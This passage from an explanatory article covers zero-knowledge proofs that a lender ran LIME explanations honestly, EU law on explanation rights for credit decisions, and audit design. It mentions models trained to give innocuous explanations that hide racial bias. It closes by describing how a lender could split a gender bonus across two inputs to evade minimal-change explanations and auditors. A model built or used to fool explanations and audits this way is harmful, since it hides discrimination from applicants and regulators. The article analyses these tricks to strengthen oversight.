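2. Alice sends her application together with a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine the altered copies of her application that LIME uses, so neither of them can steer the result.
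3. Bob returns the decision, the explanation and a proof, and Alice's computer checks the proof against his commitment.

The second step prevents Bob from choosing the seed. He cannot generate the copies until he has Alice's number, and even then he cannot try 50 different sets and keep the best.

The proof shows that the altered copies came from the two random numbers, that the committed model produced the outputs for them, and that Bob weighted the copies correctly. It also has to show that his linear model fits these outputs about as well as any could. Repeating the whole search inside the proof would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues use a shortcut. Every fitting problem of this kind has a companion problem whose values never exceed the lowest possible error. If $l(w)$ is the error of Bob's linear model, $l(w^*)$ the lowest possible error and $g$ any value from the companion problem, then

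$$g \le l(w^*) \le l(w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad l(w)-l(w^*) \le l(w)-g$$

Bob only has to supply a $g$ close to his model's error, $l(w)$. For example, if $l(w)$ is 2.00 and $g$ is 1.99, no linear model can have an error more than 0.01 lower than his.

Yadav and colleagues also tested a variant called BorderLIME. When an applicant is far from being accepted, the model may reject every altered copy of her application, which leaves LIME no difference in decisions to explain. BorderLIME moves away from the application in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the model at the nearest point where it changed. The table shows the resources needed for small neural networks, using the version of each method that the researchers considered most practical.

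| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Alice could check either proof on an ordinary computer. Producing the proofs would take Bob more computation, but a manageable amount. With LIME, proofs for 10,000 applicants would take about eight days on one server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, like the one in the experiments.

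The models were tiny, however. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Cryptographic software of this kind works with whole numbers, so the networks had to be converted, which reduced their accuracy by about 1%. Each proof also has to cover the model's output for all 300 altered copies, so a language model with billions of weights would require vastly more computation.

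A valid proof also doesn't show whether LIME was a good method for the purpose. If Bob committed to a deceptive model like those Slack and colleagues built, he could still produce a valid proof that LIME gave race a score near zero. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a company from training a model to produce innocuous explanations. They suggest that companies could also prove how they trained their models, and other researchers have worked on such proofs. Someone would still have to judge whether the training method was acceptable.

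### What the law requires

Alice requested her explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on what this means. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the summary in the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual does.

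The ruling does not specify which counterfactual to send when there are many. But Bob's letter would probably not comply, because Alice could not learn from it that he had used her gender. To comply, he would have to explain how the model used her gender, income and years of work, and he could then add any counterfactual he liked.

The EU's AI Act also imposes duties for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit assessment, according to National Law Review. Article 13 requires developers to build these systems so that the companies using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking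 into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*. Article 14 doesn't specify which tools these should be.

Article 86 entitles people like Alice to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

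In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose official text is on EUR-Lex. The dates for a loan model are now:

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right of access | The person affected | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The company that uses the system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |
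| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | 2 August 2026, with a complication |

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. The amending law also exempts most systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the exemption extends to Article 86, so Bob could avoid all three duties for years by keeping his current model. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 despite the exemption.

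*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains a similar right. But the GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without human involvement, so Article 86 could matter most where an employee signs off on the model's recommendation.

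None of these European rules specifies a method, a seed or a ranking, or requires providers to disclose the explanations they rejected. American credit law comes closer to specifying a ranking, because lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, generally no more than four. They may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

Technical standards could fill some of the gap in Europe, because the AI Act presumes that a system that meets an official standard complies with the corresponding requirements. But according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

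The amending law strengthens some auditors. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, now supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to give it access to a system, explain the system and keep the relevant data, and it can appoint outside auditors. It can also fine companies for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Of these European rules, this one comes closest to prohibiting selection, because five genuine files can be both incomplete and misleading. The power would cover many AI agents sold by the large developers, but not a lender's own scoring model.

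### Costs and ways around the rules

Companies often object that explanations and audits would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that national law may not automatically deny access to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This protects the company from its competitors, but Alice may have to rely on a regulator's judgement of material she never reads. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this conflict only when the question is whether the company followed its method.

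Access to full records also affects other people's privacy. Bob's 50 files contain the incomes and work histories of 50 men who never complained. The auditor can limit the intrusion by asking for a numbered list without names, drawing five numbers and requesting only those files. Made-up applications expose nobody's data, although they may not resemble real ones.

If an auditor takes half an hour to read a file, reading 50 files takes 25 hours, and reading the 300 needed to catch a 1% deviation rate takes 150. Rerunning a declared procedure by computer takes much less time, which is one reason to require providers to disclose all their code and seeds.

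A known procedure is also easier to game, so an auditor benefits from keeping her own tests secret. Bob's explanation procedure can still be published in advance, as long as the auditor's tests stay secret until he has committed to a model and can no longer adapt it to them.

Bob could also design the model around the published rule. Suppose he must send the explanation with the fewest changes, and Alice has 80 of the 100 points she needs. If the model gives men 30 points for their gender, changing that one entry would be enough. Bob could instead give 15 points for the entry "man" and 15 for the title "Mr". Every real applicant would get the same score, but an explanation about gender would need two changes, so one about income that needs only one change would rank ahead of it. An auditor who changed only the gender entry would also miss the bias, since 15 points would not get Alice the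 loan. The auditor would have to know that the two entries belong together and change both.
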